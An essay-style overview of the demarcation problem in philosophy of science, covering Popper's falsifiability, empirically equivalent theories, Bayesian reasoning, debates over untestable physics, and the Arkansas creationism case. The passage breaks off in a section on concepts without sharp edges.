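# Falsifiability, experimental feedback and the demarcation of science from untestable theories

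## The problem of rival theories that predict the same observations

In the philosophy of science, the demarcation problem is how to distinguish science from non-science or pseudoscience. The best-known answer comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. On this view, scientists sort good theories from bad by testing them against observations that could contradict them. But sometimes two incompatible theories predict exactly the same observations. No test can then favour either one, so scientists need some other basis for choosing between them, or a reason not to choose.

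Scott Alexander gives a simple example in *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Paleontologists explain dinosaur fossils by supposing that dinosaurs lived, died and left their bones in the rock. A creationist replies that Satan buried the bones to mislead us. (Readers who think science may not consider demons can put an alien in his place.) Both accounts predict the same fossils in the same places. Paleontologists expect to find plesiosaurs, which swam, in places that were under water in the Mesozoic, and tyrannosaurs in places that were dry land. A deceiver who wanted people to believe the paleontologists would bury each skeleton where they expect it. Alexander also assumes that this Satan is good at hiding, so the lack of any other trace of him doesn't count against the story.

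### Science, meaning and belief

Someone who hears the Satan story might object that it isn't science, that it is meaningless, or that nobody should believe it. These are different objections, but people often offer an argument for one as if it established another.

In *Science*, a lecture on his own early work, Popper (1962) wrote that his falsifiability criterion was meant to solve neither a problem of meaningfulness nor a problem of truth or acceptability. He pointed out that science often errs and that pseudoscience "may happen to stumble on the truth". One of his examples is the idea that the Moon causes the tides, which is true but grew out of astrological lore about heavenly influences. Galileo rejected it, in Popper's view because of that origin. Newton's theory of gravity, by contrast, was excellent science but turned out to be, strictly speaking, false.

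Around 1930, the logical positivists of the Vienna Circle mixed up the question of whether a statement is scientific with the question of whether it has meaning. They held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. On this view, a claim that no observation could ever verify is meaningless, so there is nothing to believe or disbelieve. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) objected that you can dismiss any inconvenient question as meaningless if you define "meaning" narrowly enough. Untestable ideas also often develop into testable ones, which would be strange if they were meaningless. Popper's examples include the account of evolution by trial and error that Empedocles gave in ancient Greece.

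The remaining question is how confident anyone should be that a theory is true. A court or a school board may need to rule on whether a doctrine counts as science, but the ruling doesn't settle how strongly to believe it. For theories with identical predictions, this is the hardest of the three questions, and much of the dispute about them comes from people answering one of the other two and thinking they have answered this one.

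The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) sets out the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinctions between three terms, from broadest to narrowest. "Non-scientific" is a neutral term for everything outside science, including metaphysics and religion. "Unscientific" implies some conflict with science and includes honest mistakes such as a miscalculation. A doctrine is "pseudoscientific" only if it is not scientific and its main proponents present it as science, or as the most reliable knowledge of its subject. Hansson imagines a biochemist who misreads a single faulty experiment on a muscle protein, which is bad science but not pseudoscience. If she goes on to run a series of sloppy experiments, and takes them all to support a role for the protein that other scientists reject, her work becomes pseudoscience because she is now promoting a deviant doctrine.

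What Popper wanted to distinguish from science changed over the years. In 1933 he introduced the German term for the demarcation problem and defined it as the search for a criterion to separate "empirical-scientific" assertions from "metaphysical" ones. His 1935 book distinguished the empirical sciences from mathematics, logic and metaphysics. Pseudoscience appears in neither text. He introduced it in a lecture on his early work, which he gave in Cambridge in 1953 and published in 1957. There he recalled that he had wanted to distinguish science from pseudoscience since 1919.

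If physicists propose a theory and openly admit that nobody can test it, they are doing metaphysics by the standard of 1935. Calling the theory pseudoscience adds an accusation about how they present it. An essay in the magazine *Aeon*, which Slate Star Codex quotes at length, makes that accusation when it describes theories of parallel universes as metaphysics "masquerading as science". The accusation might be fair, but it needs evidence about how the physicists present their theories, as well as about whether the theories can be tested.

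### How a theory yields a prediction

A theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between any two masses, but the law alone isn't enough to work out where Uranus will be next March. An astronomer has to add auxiliary assumptions about how many other bodies are pulling on Uranus, how heavy they are, where they started, and how the telescope and the air affect the light.

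The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction shows the physicist that a group of hypotheses contains at least one error, but not where the error lies. Suppose a theory T and all its auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O. If O fails to happen, it follows only that T and A are not both true. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body.

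Two episodes from astronomy, both involving Urbain Le Verrier, show how much depends on the guess. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. François Arago of the Paris Observatory asked Le Verrier to look into it. Le Verrier kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew all the planets. According to Astronomy's *March 11, 1811* (2026), he published a position for an unknown planet in June 1846, found his French colleagues uninterested, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle looked on 23 September, the day the letter arrived, and found Neptune within a degree of the calculated position.

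Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury. William Sheehan and Tony Misch tell the story in the journal issue that Ridpath (2016) introduced in *From the Editor*. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the other planets explained 527 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) but left another 38 unexplained. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later corrected the excess to 43. Le Verrier again kept Newton's law and added matter. At first he preferred a ring of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit, since a single planet heavy enough to cause the excess should have been visible during eclipses. Then a country doctor wrote that he had seen a dark spot crossing the Sun. Le Verrier went to question him, came away convinced, and named the planet Vulcan.

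Astronomers searched for Vulcan during eclipses for almost fifty years. The search largely ended in 1908, when cameras on Flint Island in the Pacific recorded 300 stars in the region around the Sun, all of them already known. Others had tried to explain Mercury's motion in different ways. In 1894 Asaph Hall changed the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016, which fitted Mercury but gave unacceptable results for the Moon. Hugo von Seeliger later proposed clouds of fine particles around the Sun, and Newcomb was satisfied that this saved Newton's law. Then in November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated Mercury's motion from his new general theory of relativity, without any extra matter, and got 43 arcseconds.

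Le Verrier used the same strategy twice, and it led him to a real planet, Neptune, and to one that did not exist, Vulcan. He could not have told the two cases apart by logic alone. Popper accepted that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because a defender can always say that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. That is partly why he asked for rules of method as well as a logical criterion. Still, people could check whether Neptune and Vulcan existed, and in both cases checking eventually gave an answer.

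### Empirical equivalence and underdetermination

Duhem's difficulty is deciding what to give up when a prediction fails. The planted fossils raise a different difficulty, because no prediction fails and two theories remain. Theories are underdetermined when the evidence does not settle which of them to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls Duhem's difficulty "holist" underdetermination and the difficulty about rival theories "contrastive" underdetermination. From here on, "underdetermination" means the contrastive kind.

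Two theories are empirically equivalent if they agree on every possible observation, including those nobody will ever make. Wolf and Read (2025) define this more strictly in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*. A theory has many models, each a complete way the world could be if the theory were true. Each model has an empirical substructure, which is the part that observers could in principle detect. Two theories are empirically equivalent when the empirical substructures of their models match exactly. Agreement on the data collected so far is a much weaker condition, and cases of underdetermination differ in how far the theories agree.

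Temporary underdetermination, which many philosophers call "transient", ends once someone gathers the right data. In 1915, for example, Einstein's theory could account for Mercury's orbit, and so could Newton's if there was dust near the Sun, as Seeliger had proposed. But the two theories predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by different amounts, and measurements at the 1919 eclipse favoured Einstein's prediction.

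Strong underdetermination holds between theories that are empirically equivalent, so no data could ever decide between them. The standard example, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, takes Newton's physics and adds either that the universe as a whole is at absolute rest or that it is drifting at some constant velocity. Adding the same constant velocity *v* to every body in the universe shifts each of them by the same amount, *vt*, after a time *t*, so the distances between them are what they would have been anyway. Their accelerations are also the same, because *v* is constant. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation involve only distances, masses and accelerations, so every measurement comes out as before. Philosophers disagree about whether serious scientific theories ever have rivals of this exact sort.

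*Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (Pitts, 2011) describes permanent underdetermination between theories whose predictions differ, but by amounts that can be made too small to measure. Its example is the mass of the photon, the particle of light. In Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the photon has no mass. In Alexandre Proca's theory, it has a mass *m* that can take any positive value, so there is an infinite family of theories, one for each value. As *m* approaches zero, Proca's predictions get arbitrarily close to Maxwell's. A better experiment can rule out larger masses, and it could refute Maxwell's theory by detecting a mass. But if Maxwell's theory is right, no experiment will ever show that it is, because some masses will always be too small for the available instruments to detect.

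The terms are not quite standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "permanent" for underdetermination by all possible evidence, which would include the drifting universe. Still, distinguishing the two kinds is useful. With the drifting universe, one may suspect that there is only one theory, stated in two ways. Pitts notes that nobody can say this about the photon theories, because theories whose predictions differ, even slightly, can't be the same theory.

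### What evidence does to the odds

Probability theory gives a compact way of saying what goes wrong in these cases. Bayes's theorem states how evidence should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. For two rivals H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence *e*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation for Bayes' rule*, give it in its odds form:

P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)]

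P(H₁) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(e | H₁) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H₁ | e) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence comes in. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Vulcan is again a useful example, here with invented numbers. An astronomer starts out thinking the planet is as likely to exist as not, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. A search during an eclipse would miss a real Vulcan one time in ten, and would certainly find nothing if Vulcan didn't exist. The search finds nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 to 1 and the odds that Vulcan exists fall to 1 to 10. After two more empty searches, the odds are 1 to 1,000, provided the searches' chances of missing the planet are independent. The astronomer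 never refutes Vulcan outright, but another expedition to look for it is soon not worth the money.

Suppose that H₁ and H₂ are empirically equivalent and give every possible observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds however many experiments are done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, but here the evidence can undermine other hypotheses and never just one of the pair. In the photon case the ratio need not be exactly 1, but a small enough mass will bring it as close to 1 as you like. Temporary underdetermination is more hopeful, because some experiment not yet done has a ratio well away from 1.

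Any reasonable preference between two empirically equivalent theories therefore has to come from the priors. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine where the priors should come from, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Four positions

Philosophers and scientists have responded in four main ways. Some require testability and exclude from science any claim that no possible observation could bear on, however attractive the claim. Others reject any single test and weigh many standards, including the quality of the evidence and how a theory's supporters treat criticism. A third group, including Alexander, would choose the theory that is simpler or explains more, and considers that choice a proper part of science. The rest decline to choose, either because they withhold belief about whatever can't be observed, as van Fraassen allows, or because they suspect, like the philosopher John Norton,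 that the supposed rivals may be one theory in two formulations.

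## The view that only testable theories are scientific

Popper arrived at his criterion as a student in Vienna in 1919, while comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis, and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper's friends admired the last three theories because they seemed to explain everything. A Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, even in what the paper left out, and Freud's followers found it constantly in their clinical work.

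While helping at clinics that Adler had set up for children in working-class districts, Popper once described to him a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler easily explained it by feelings of inferiority, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

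Popper imagined two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, turning his drives to a higher purpose. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that would not fit both theories. Their admirers took this as the best argument for them, but he came to see it as their weakness.

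Einstein's theory was different because it could easily have failed. It implied that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear to have moved slightly away from it, and astronomers could check this by photographing the same stars during an eclipse and again at night. The absence of a shift would have refuted the theory. Popper wrote that everybody before Einstein would have expected no shift, though he admitted in a footnote that this was a little too simple, because classical physics can produce about half of the effect if light behaves like a stream of projectiles.

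If a theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well, it did not make the actual result especially likely, so by Bayes's theorem the result can do little to raise the theory's probability. Popper would not have put it this way, because he denied that evidence makes theories probable at all.

### What a theory rules out

Popper denied it because of the problem of induction, which is how to justify a step from particular observations to a general law. However many white swans we have seen, it doesn't follow that all swans are white. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper pointed out that any general principle allowing this step would itself be a general claim about the world. If we learned the principle from experience, we would need another principle to justify that inference, and so on without end. Saying only that the law is probable doesn't help, since that claim needs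 the same kind of support.

A single black swan is enough to show, by ordinary deduction, that not all swans are white. Reports of particular events can thus contradict a universal law, but they can never establish one. Popper built his criterion on this asymmetry. It also gave him an argument against the Vienna Circle, whose demand for verification would have ruled out the laws of nature along with metaphysics.

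To state his criterion exactly, Popper first considered calling a theory empirical if it lets us deduce new particular statements from other particular statements. This was too broad, because it admitted claims that no observation could test. For example, the claim that every event has a cause, combined with a report of an earthquake, implies that the earthquake had a cause, but no observation could test the general claim. Popper therefore defined a theory as falsifiable if it is logically incompatible with at least one basic statement. The basic statements that contradict a theory are its potential falsifiers.

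The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that basic statements have the form "There is an X at Y". The law of conservation of energy, for example, is incompatible with the statement that there is a perpetual motion machine in a certain region of space and time, so that statement is a potential falsifier of the law. "It will rain here tomorrow" has potential falsifiers, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none. Popper held that the more a theory prohibits, the more it tells us about the world, and he identified a theory's simplicity with its degree of falsifiability. Defining falsifiability by potential falsifiers has logical difficulties. For example, a theory built to copy another's predictions has the same potential falsifiers.

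A theory can be falsifiable without anyone having falsified it. Popper required more than one or two stray reports to count a theory as falsified. He thought scientists should reject it only when they discover a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and the hypothesis describing that effect must itself have passed tests. The country doctor's report of a dark spot crossing the Sun contradicted the claim that there is no planet inside Mercury's orbit. But nobody could reproduce the sighting, so by Popper's standard it did not refute that claim.

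Someone still has to decide that the effect is real, and Popper did not think this decision could rest on proof either. He compared it to a jury's verdict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jurors hear evidence and follow rules, then agree on a statement of fact, which a higher court may later overturn. Similarly, researchers agree to accept a basic statement and stop testing it for now, but anyone with a reason to doubt it can reopen the question.

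Popper calls a theory corroborated when it survives severe tests. Corroboration describes how the theory has done so far. It does not mean that the theory is true, or even probable, and the theory may fail the next test. Observations that agree with a theory corroborate it only if they came from a serious attempt to refute it, which is why Adler's thousand cases gave his theory so little support.

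### Rules against rescuing a theory

People often reduce Popper's view to the logical criterion and leave out his rules of method. Popper listed four ways to save a theory from an awkward result: add an ad hoc assumption, change a definition, question the experimenter's reliability or honesty, or question the competence of the theorist who derived the prediction. The philosopher Hans Cornelius gave an example of changing a definition. If the melting point of lead is part of the definition of "lead", a metal that resembles lead but melts at another temperature is not lead, so no experiment can refute the statement about the melting point. Popper replied that the scientific statement is about the element with atomic number 82, whatever we call it.

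Since logic allows all of these moves, Popper argued that scientists should decide not to make them. He compared the rules of science to those of chess, which are conventions and not laws of logic. The highest rule, which governs the choice of the others, is that no rule of procedure may protect any scientific statement against falsification. Under one of the lower rules, testing never ends, so anyone who declares a theory finally verified has stopped doing science. Under another, scientists may not drop a hypothesis that has passed its tests without a good reason, such as a failed prediction or the arrival of a more testable replacement.

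Popper allowed new auxiliary assumptions if they made the whole system more testable. By this rule, Le Verrier was right to propose Neptune, because he told Galle where to point his telescope. The rule also allowed his proposal of Vulcan, because astronomers could look for it and fail to find it. Popper's own example of a good addition was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, under which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same quantum state.

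His example of a bad one shows how hard the rule can be to apply. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium supposed to carry light, and had found nothing. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies contract by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and served only to restore agreement with experiment. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did have some. Popper conceded the mistake in a later note, but said the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity and could illustrate that assumptions are ad hoc to different degrees.

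Under these rules, a theory can lose its scientific standing. According to Popper, some early versions of Marxism made testable predictions, for instance about the character of the coming social revolution, and the predictions failed. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree. This saved the theory but made it irrefutable.

Popper thought psychoanalysis had been untestable from the start, though he believed that Freud and Adler had seen many important things that might one day become part of a testable psychology. He wanted analysts to agree in advance on which observations would count against psychoanalysis itself, and not just against one patient's diagnosis. The philosopher Norman Swartz, in a note to his edition of *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories* (1962), suggests that the theory of repression may have served to rescue psychoanalysis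 from refutation. If analysts trace adult neuroses to childhood trauma and a patient remembers no trauma, some of them would say that the patient has repressed the memory.

Under these rules, people can defend even Newton's mechanics unscientifically. Popper called it as scientific as you like, but said that people who defend it until someone conclusively disproves it have the opposite of a scientific attitude. To find out whether a doctrine is scientific in his sense, we have to look at both its textbooks and what its supporters do when a prediction fails.

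### Popper on natural selection

Popper also misjudged natural selection, as he later acknowledged. In the 1970s he called the theory "almost tautological" and described Darwinism as a metaphysical research programme. He meant that it could not be tested but was still of great value to science, because it raised detailed problems and showed biologists what an acceptable solution would look like.

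He took back part of this in a 1977 lecture, which Critical Rationalism's *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution* (2010) excerpts. He explained that leading Darwinists had influenced him. Some of their statements of the theory amounted to saying that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The biologist C. H. Waddington called natural selection a tautology but also credited it with enormous explanatory power. Popper now saw that something must be wrong, since a tautology explains nothing.

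Popper had changed his mind about whether the theory of natural selection could be tested, though he still thought it worked as a research programme. He now said there were some tests, even experimental ones, and that in industrial melanism (the spread of dark moths in sooty districts) people could watch selection happening. But he said really severe tests were harder to find than for comparable theories in physics or chemistry.

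Creationists often quote the first verdict and leave out the second. But the episode does expose a real difficulty, because Popper had judged a careless statement of the theory, and whether a theory has potential falsifiers can depend on who states it. Physicists who call a rival's theory untestable may also be judging a careless statement of it.

### Defending the name of science

By 2014, some physicists were arguing that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory did not need to be tested by experiment. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, the cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk objected that this would break with centuries of tradition. They were concerned with string theory, which requires extra dimensions of space, and the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of many.

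Their test is to ask what possible observation would persuade a theorist that their theory is wrong and lead them to abandon it. If there is none, they say, the theory is not scientific. The question covers both halves of Popper's view, because a theorist cannot honestly name such an observation if the theory has no potential falsifiers, or if it has some but the theorist means to explain every one of them away.

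Ellis and Silk suggested that journals could move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical cosmology, and that physics departments could reconsider how far such work should dominate them. As Physics Today's *Could the evolution of theoretical physics harm public trust in science* reports, they also warned that politicians and religious fundamentalists were already questioning results on climate change and evolution, and that scientists could defend themselves only by sticking to testability. This is a good reason for physicists to be careful about what they call science, but it has no bearing on whether there are other universes.

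The science writer Jim Baggott is even more concerned about what the public hears. In Prospect's *The problem with “multiverse theories”* (2018), he argues that multiverse "theory" isn't a theory, because it has no accepted equations for calculating predictions. He thinks physicists use it to fill gaps in their explanations, much as Newton used God. He calls "post-empirical science" an oxymoron, and complains that multiverse theorists often don't tell the public that their ideas have a different status from relativity. He says one leading theorist declared the many worlds of quantum mechanics to be as real as dinosaurs once were. Baggott would like reporters to treat a professor's claims as they treat a politician's, and look for someone who disagrees.

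Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, agrees with nearly all of Ellis and Silk's article but would still call string theory and the multiverse science. In *Is falsifiability essential to science* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he points out that nobody could look for the Higgs boson until physicists had built a large enough collider, so a theory that no one can test today may be testable later. But he denies that anyone should have much confidence in a theory that no conceivable observation could show to be wrong. His objection is about what to believe, a question Popper never meant his criterion to settle.

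Ellis and Silk had called for a conference, and one took place in Munich in December 2015. Ellis reported afterwards that the string theorists there acknowledged that their theory was not confirmed in the sense of being verified. Coyne took this as support for his position. This acknowledgement is hard to read as agreement that string theory isn't science, and many of those present thought the work should continue.

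### Why theorists need experiments

The astrophysicist Avi Loeb is more interested in how physicists find out that they are wrong than in what counts as science. In Scientific American's *Theoretical Physics Is Pointless without Experimental Tests*, he describes physics as a dialogue with nature that some theorists would prefer to turn into a monologue. His main example is Einstein, who late in his career dismissed both black holes and gravitational waves. Detectors picked up gravitational waves from black holes in 2015. Loeb thinks that if Einstein could be wrong about the consequences of his own theory, other theorists shouldn't trust their judgement either. He adds that nobody would have imagined quantum mechanics if experimental data hadn't forced physicists to.

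Loeb proposes that physicists take a "Galilean Oath" to value conjectures by how well they do in experiments within the physicists' own lifetimes. He compares untested conjectures to the promises of the fraudster Charles Ponzi, whose investors were happy until they asked for their money back, which Loeb calls an experimental test.

Loeb's oath is much stricter than Popper's criterion. Popper required only that some possible observation contradict the theory, while Loeb wants theories to be testable in practice, and soon. Gravitational waves, his own example, were detected almost a century after Einstein first worked on them, so under the oath physicists of Einstein's generation would have had to give the prediction little value. But the theory behind it had already passed other tests, and a more lenient oath could take that into account.

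The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder writes on her blog, Backreaction, that any time limit would be arbitrary, and that predictions nobody can yet check are still worth making because future technology may make them testable. But she thinks that work should stop if researchers aren't even trying to arrive at predictions. If such work continues, making a falsifiable prediction becomes a career risk, and theorists have good reason to avoid it.

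Hossenfelder (2017) also complains, unusually for a defender of testability, that physicists make too many falsifiable predictions. A general principle such as supersymmetry, the idea that each known kind of particle has a partner, predicts nothing until someone turns it into a specific model. Theorists can produce many models that make different predictions, and when an experiment rules one out, they can write another without giving up the principle. Each model satisfies Popper's logical criterion, yet the field learns very little. She calls this an "overproduction crisis" and compares physicists to a fly that keeps hitting a window pane.

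Hossenfelder would rather see predictions that hold across a wide range of models. Her example is Bell's inequality, which limits how strongly measurements on separated particles can be correlated if certain assumptions about locality hold. Experimental results that violate the inequality rule out a whole class of theories at once. She considers falsifiability necessary but far from sufficient, because plenty of testable hypotheses are nonsense. She calls it typical crackpot thinking to argue that an idea must be science because it can be tested.

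Hossenfelder also disagrees with Baggott about the multiverse. Some models of inflation, a rapid expansion of the early universe, make testable predictions and also imply other universes that nobody could observe. She sees nothing wrong with such a model. She objects only to scientists spending their working hours debating its unobservable consequences, which she would leave to philosophers and priests.

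### Strevens's iron rule

The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the demand for observation differently. He thinks the demand is irrational, and that science works so well partly because of this. In *The War Against Beauty*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine*, he describes what he calls the iron rule of science, under which only empirical testing counts in official argument, meaning journals and conference papers. Scientists may still privately believe a theory because it is beautiful or simple, or because it suits their religion.

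The physicist Murray Gell-Mann is his main example. By the 1950s, physicists had discovered a bewildering number of particles. Gell-Mann introduced a property called strangeness, which, like electric charge, comes in definite amounts. In 1961 he used charge and strangeness to sort many of the particles into symmetrical patterns. At a conference in July 1962, he heard about two new particles that, together with seven already known, filled nine places in a pattern of ten. He went to the blackboard and predicted the tenth, a particle with a negative charge and a strangeness of −3. Experimenters at Brookhaven, on Long Island, found it in 1964.

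In an informal talk, Gell-Mann called beauty, simplicity and elegance "a chief criterion for the selection of the correct hypothesis". But Strevens notes that Gell-Mann never appealed to them in his official publications on the theory, where he had to argue from the properties of known particles and, eventually, from the particle found at Brookhaven.

The same kind of reasoning had failed in biology. In 1821 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay proposed that every group of animals consists of five subgroups, each of which has five subgroups of its own. When a follower could find only three subgroups of birds of prey, he concluded that two more remained undiscovered. The young Charles Darwin wrote over 80 pages trying to fit the system to his ideas about evolution before deciding that the number five was absurd. By the late 1830s, naturalists had looked more closely and found that classifiers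 had often forced animals into the pattern.

Macleay's followers and Gell-Mann both saw a gap in a beautiful pattern and predicted what would fill it. Neither could have known from the pattern's beauty whether the prediction was right, and it took observation to show which one was. Strevens nevertheless thinks that beauty has succeeded too often to ignore, especially in physics, so a reasonable community would record which kinds of aesthetic argument work in which fields. The iron rule excludes all of this information, which he compares to refusing to open an envelope that probably contains something useful.

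Strevens still thinks scientists are better off with the rule, because it pushes them to collect evidence. Collecting and measuring fine detail is tedious, and most people would rather argue about the big picture. If elegance could win an official argument, ambitious scientists would focus on making elegant arguments. Since only evidence can win, even those who care most about beauty have to gather evidence, and together scientists search the possible explanations much more thoroughly than they otherwise would.

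Scientists probably couldn't keep Strevens's scorebook and let beauty count for exactly as much as it deserves, because nobody could enforce it. Theorists who have spent ten years on a theory will tend to find it elegant, and their colleagues have no good way to check that judgment, whereas a track in a bubble chamber is much harder to fake.

The iron rule is also unusual in how it treats empirically equivalent theories. Scientists can offer no official argument for one over the other, whatever they believe in private, but the rule does not class either theory as unscientific.

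### Scientific status and the risk of error

Ellis, Silk and Baggott argue mostly that untestable theories are not science, while Loeb and Strevens argue mostly that people who get no feedback from observation tend to make mistakes without noticing. Hossenfelder holds both views, which are easy to confuse.

The two claims need different kinds of support. Popper described his criterion as a proposal for a convention. He admitted that value judgements had guided him, and that people who want certainty from science would have reason to reject it. He thought the only way to argue for it was to show that it clarified other problems. So nobody can refute it just by pointing to untestable theories in physics journals. The second claim is about how people behave, so we can check it against history by looking at theories that experts found convincing before any test was possible, and seeing how they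 did when the tests came.

One can accept either claim without the other. Coyne distrusts untested theories but is willing to call them scientific. Conversely, Popper placed mathematics outside empirical science, but mathematicians don't go astray for lack of observations, because they can check each other's proofs.

The second claim also has less force for theories that are empirically equivalent. If a deceiver buried the dinosaur bones where paleontologists expect them, then paleontologists are badly wrong about the past, but they will still find bones where they predict. More feedback couldn't correct their mistake, and the lack of it doesn't make their predictions worse. String theorists have more to lose from a lack of feedback. As Hossenfelder says, their theory is testable in principle, but not by any experiment in the foreseeable future, so they could spend decades building on an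 idea that a powerful enough experiment would refute.

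## The view that science is marked by evidence and conduct, not by one test

Many philosophers think that astronomy is good science and astrology is not, but deny that falsifiability is what separates them. Larry Laudan went further than most in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), arguing that philosophers had been trying to separate science from non-science since Aristotle, had never succeeded, and should stop trying.

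He thought a proper criterion would give conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A condition is necessary if nothing counts as science without it, and conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets them all counts as science. A philosopher needs necessary conditions to show that astrology isn't science, and sufficient conditions to show that astronomy is.

Laudan then examined the proposed criteria, as Pigliucci recounts in *The Demarcation Problem*. Aristotle wanted scientific knowledge to rest on logical demonstration, but by the nineteenth century philosophers had accepted that any theory might turn out to be wrong. Aristotle also wanted scientists to know why things happen and not just how to get results, yet astronomers before Copernicus could predict the planets' positions without knowing what moved them. Falsifiability would count astrology as a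 science, because astrologers make claims that people can test and have tested. Laudan concluded that the activities we call sciences are too varied for any criterion to work, and that "pseudo-science" and "unscientific" are "hollow phrases which do only emotive work for us".

Laudan wanted philosophers to say what it is reasonable to believe, and thought they could do that without deciding what to call science. On this view, we can skip the argument about whether the story that Satan planted the fossils is scientific. But we still have to decide whether to believe it, and Laudan's argument doesn't help with that when every bone fits both the story and the rival account.

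### Creationism in court

Laudan wrote his paper because of a trial over Arkansas's Act 590, a 1981 law that required public schools to give "balanced treatment" to evolution and "creation science". The Act defined creation science to include a sudden creation from nothing, a worldwide flood and a "relatively recent" beginning of the Earth. The philosopher Michael Ruse testified against the law and offered the court several criteria of science, including falsifiability.

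In *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* (1982), a federal district court accepted most of what Ruse and the scientists had told it. Judge William Overton wrote that science is guided by natural law, explains things by natural law, is testable against the empirical world, reaches only tentative conclusions, and is falsifiable. He found that creation from nothing was not science because it depends on supernatural intervention.

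Overton also argued from the creationists' conduct. They started from the Book of Genesis and looked for evidence to support it, and the Creation Research Society admitted only members who believed that Genesis was historically and scientifically true. Overton wrote that people may approach an inquiry however they like, but can't call their method scientific if they start with a conclusion and refuse to change it whatever the evidence.

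The state's lawyers treated any evidence against evolution as evidence for creation, which is valid only if there are no other possibilities. One of their own witnesses, the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, favored a third possibility, that comets had brought life to Earth. Overton noted that few scientists accepted this theory but said that Wickramasinghe had at least used scientific methods. Wickramasinghe also testified that "no rational scientist" would believe that the Earth was less than a million years old, or that a worldwide flood could explain its geology.

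Laudan agreed that creationism was bad, but objected that it was testable and false. Creationist writers say the Earth is between 6,000 and 20,000 years old, which geologists can check. Wickramasinghe's testimony makes sense only if the evidence bears on the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan also complained that Ruse must have known that most philosophers of science had by then rejected, or at least seriously questioned, falsifiability as a criterion.

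Pigliucci suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Creationists who say the Earth is young have made a testable claim. When geologists produce old rocks, the creationists can admit they were wrong or say that God made the world look old to test our faith. The claim that the Earth is young is false, as Laudan said, and the claim that God made it look old is untestable, as Ruse said. Pigliucci calls this second claim the "last Thursday" defence and says that it deserves no further comment. But it is almost the same as the story of the planted fossils, so anyone who wants to know what is wrong with that story needs an explanation of what is wrong with this defence.

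The judge could have struck down the law without defining science. The Berkley Center's *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* explains that he found it unconstitutional because it had no valid legislative purpose and advanced religion. The ruling did not bind courts outside the district, but NCSE's *McLean v. Arkansas* notes that the Supreme Court considered it in *Edwards v. Aguillard* and reached a similar decision. TalkOrigins lists a later case, *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), about intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer's work. A federal judge again ruled that the doctrine was not science and that a public school could not teach it as science.

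### Concepts without sharp edges

Pigliucci and Boudry, in *Why the Demarcation Problem Matters*, reply that Laudan's standard was too strict. We can learn a lot about a concept and keep using it even if we can't define it without exceptions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Many games have a winner, but not all do, and no short list of features covers chess, football and solitaire while leaving out everything that isn't a game, yet people still know what a game is. Biologists have argued about how to define a species since Aristotle, and they still use the word.

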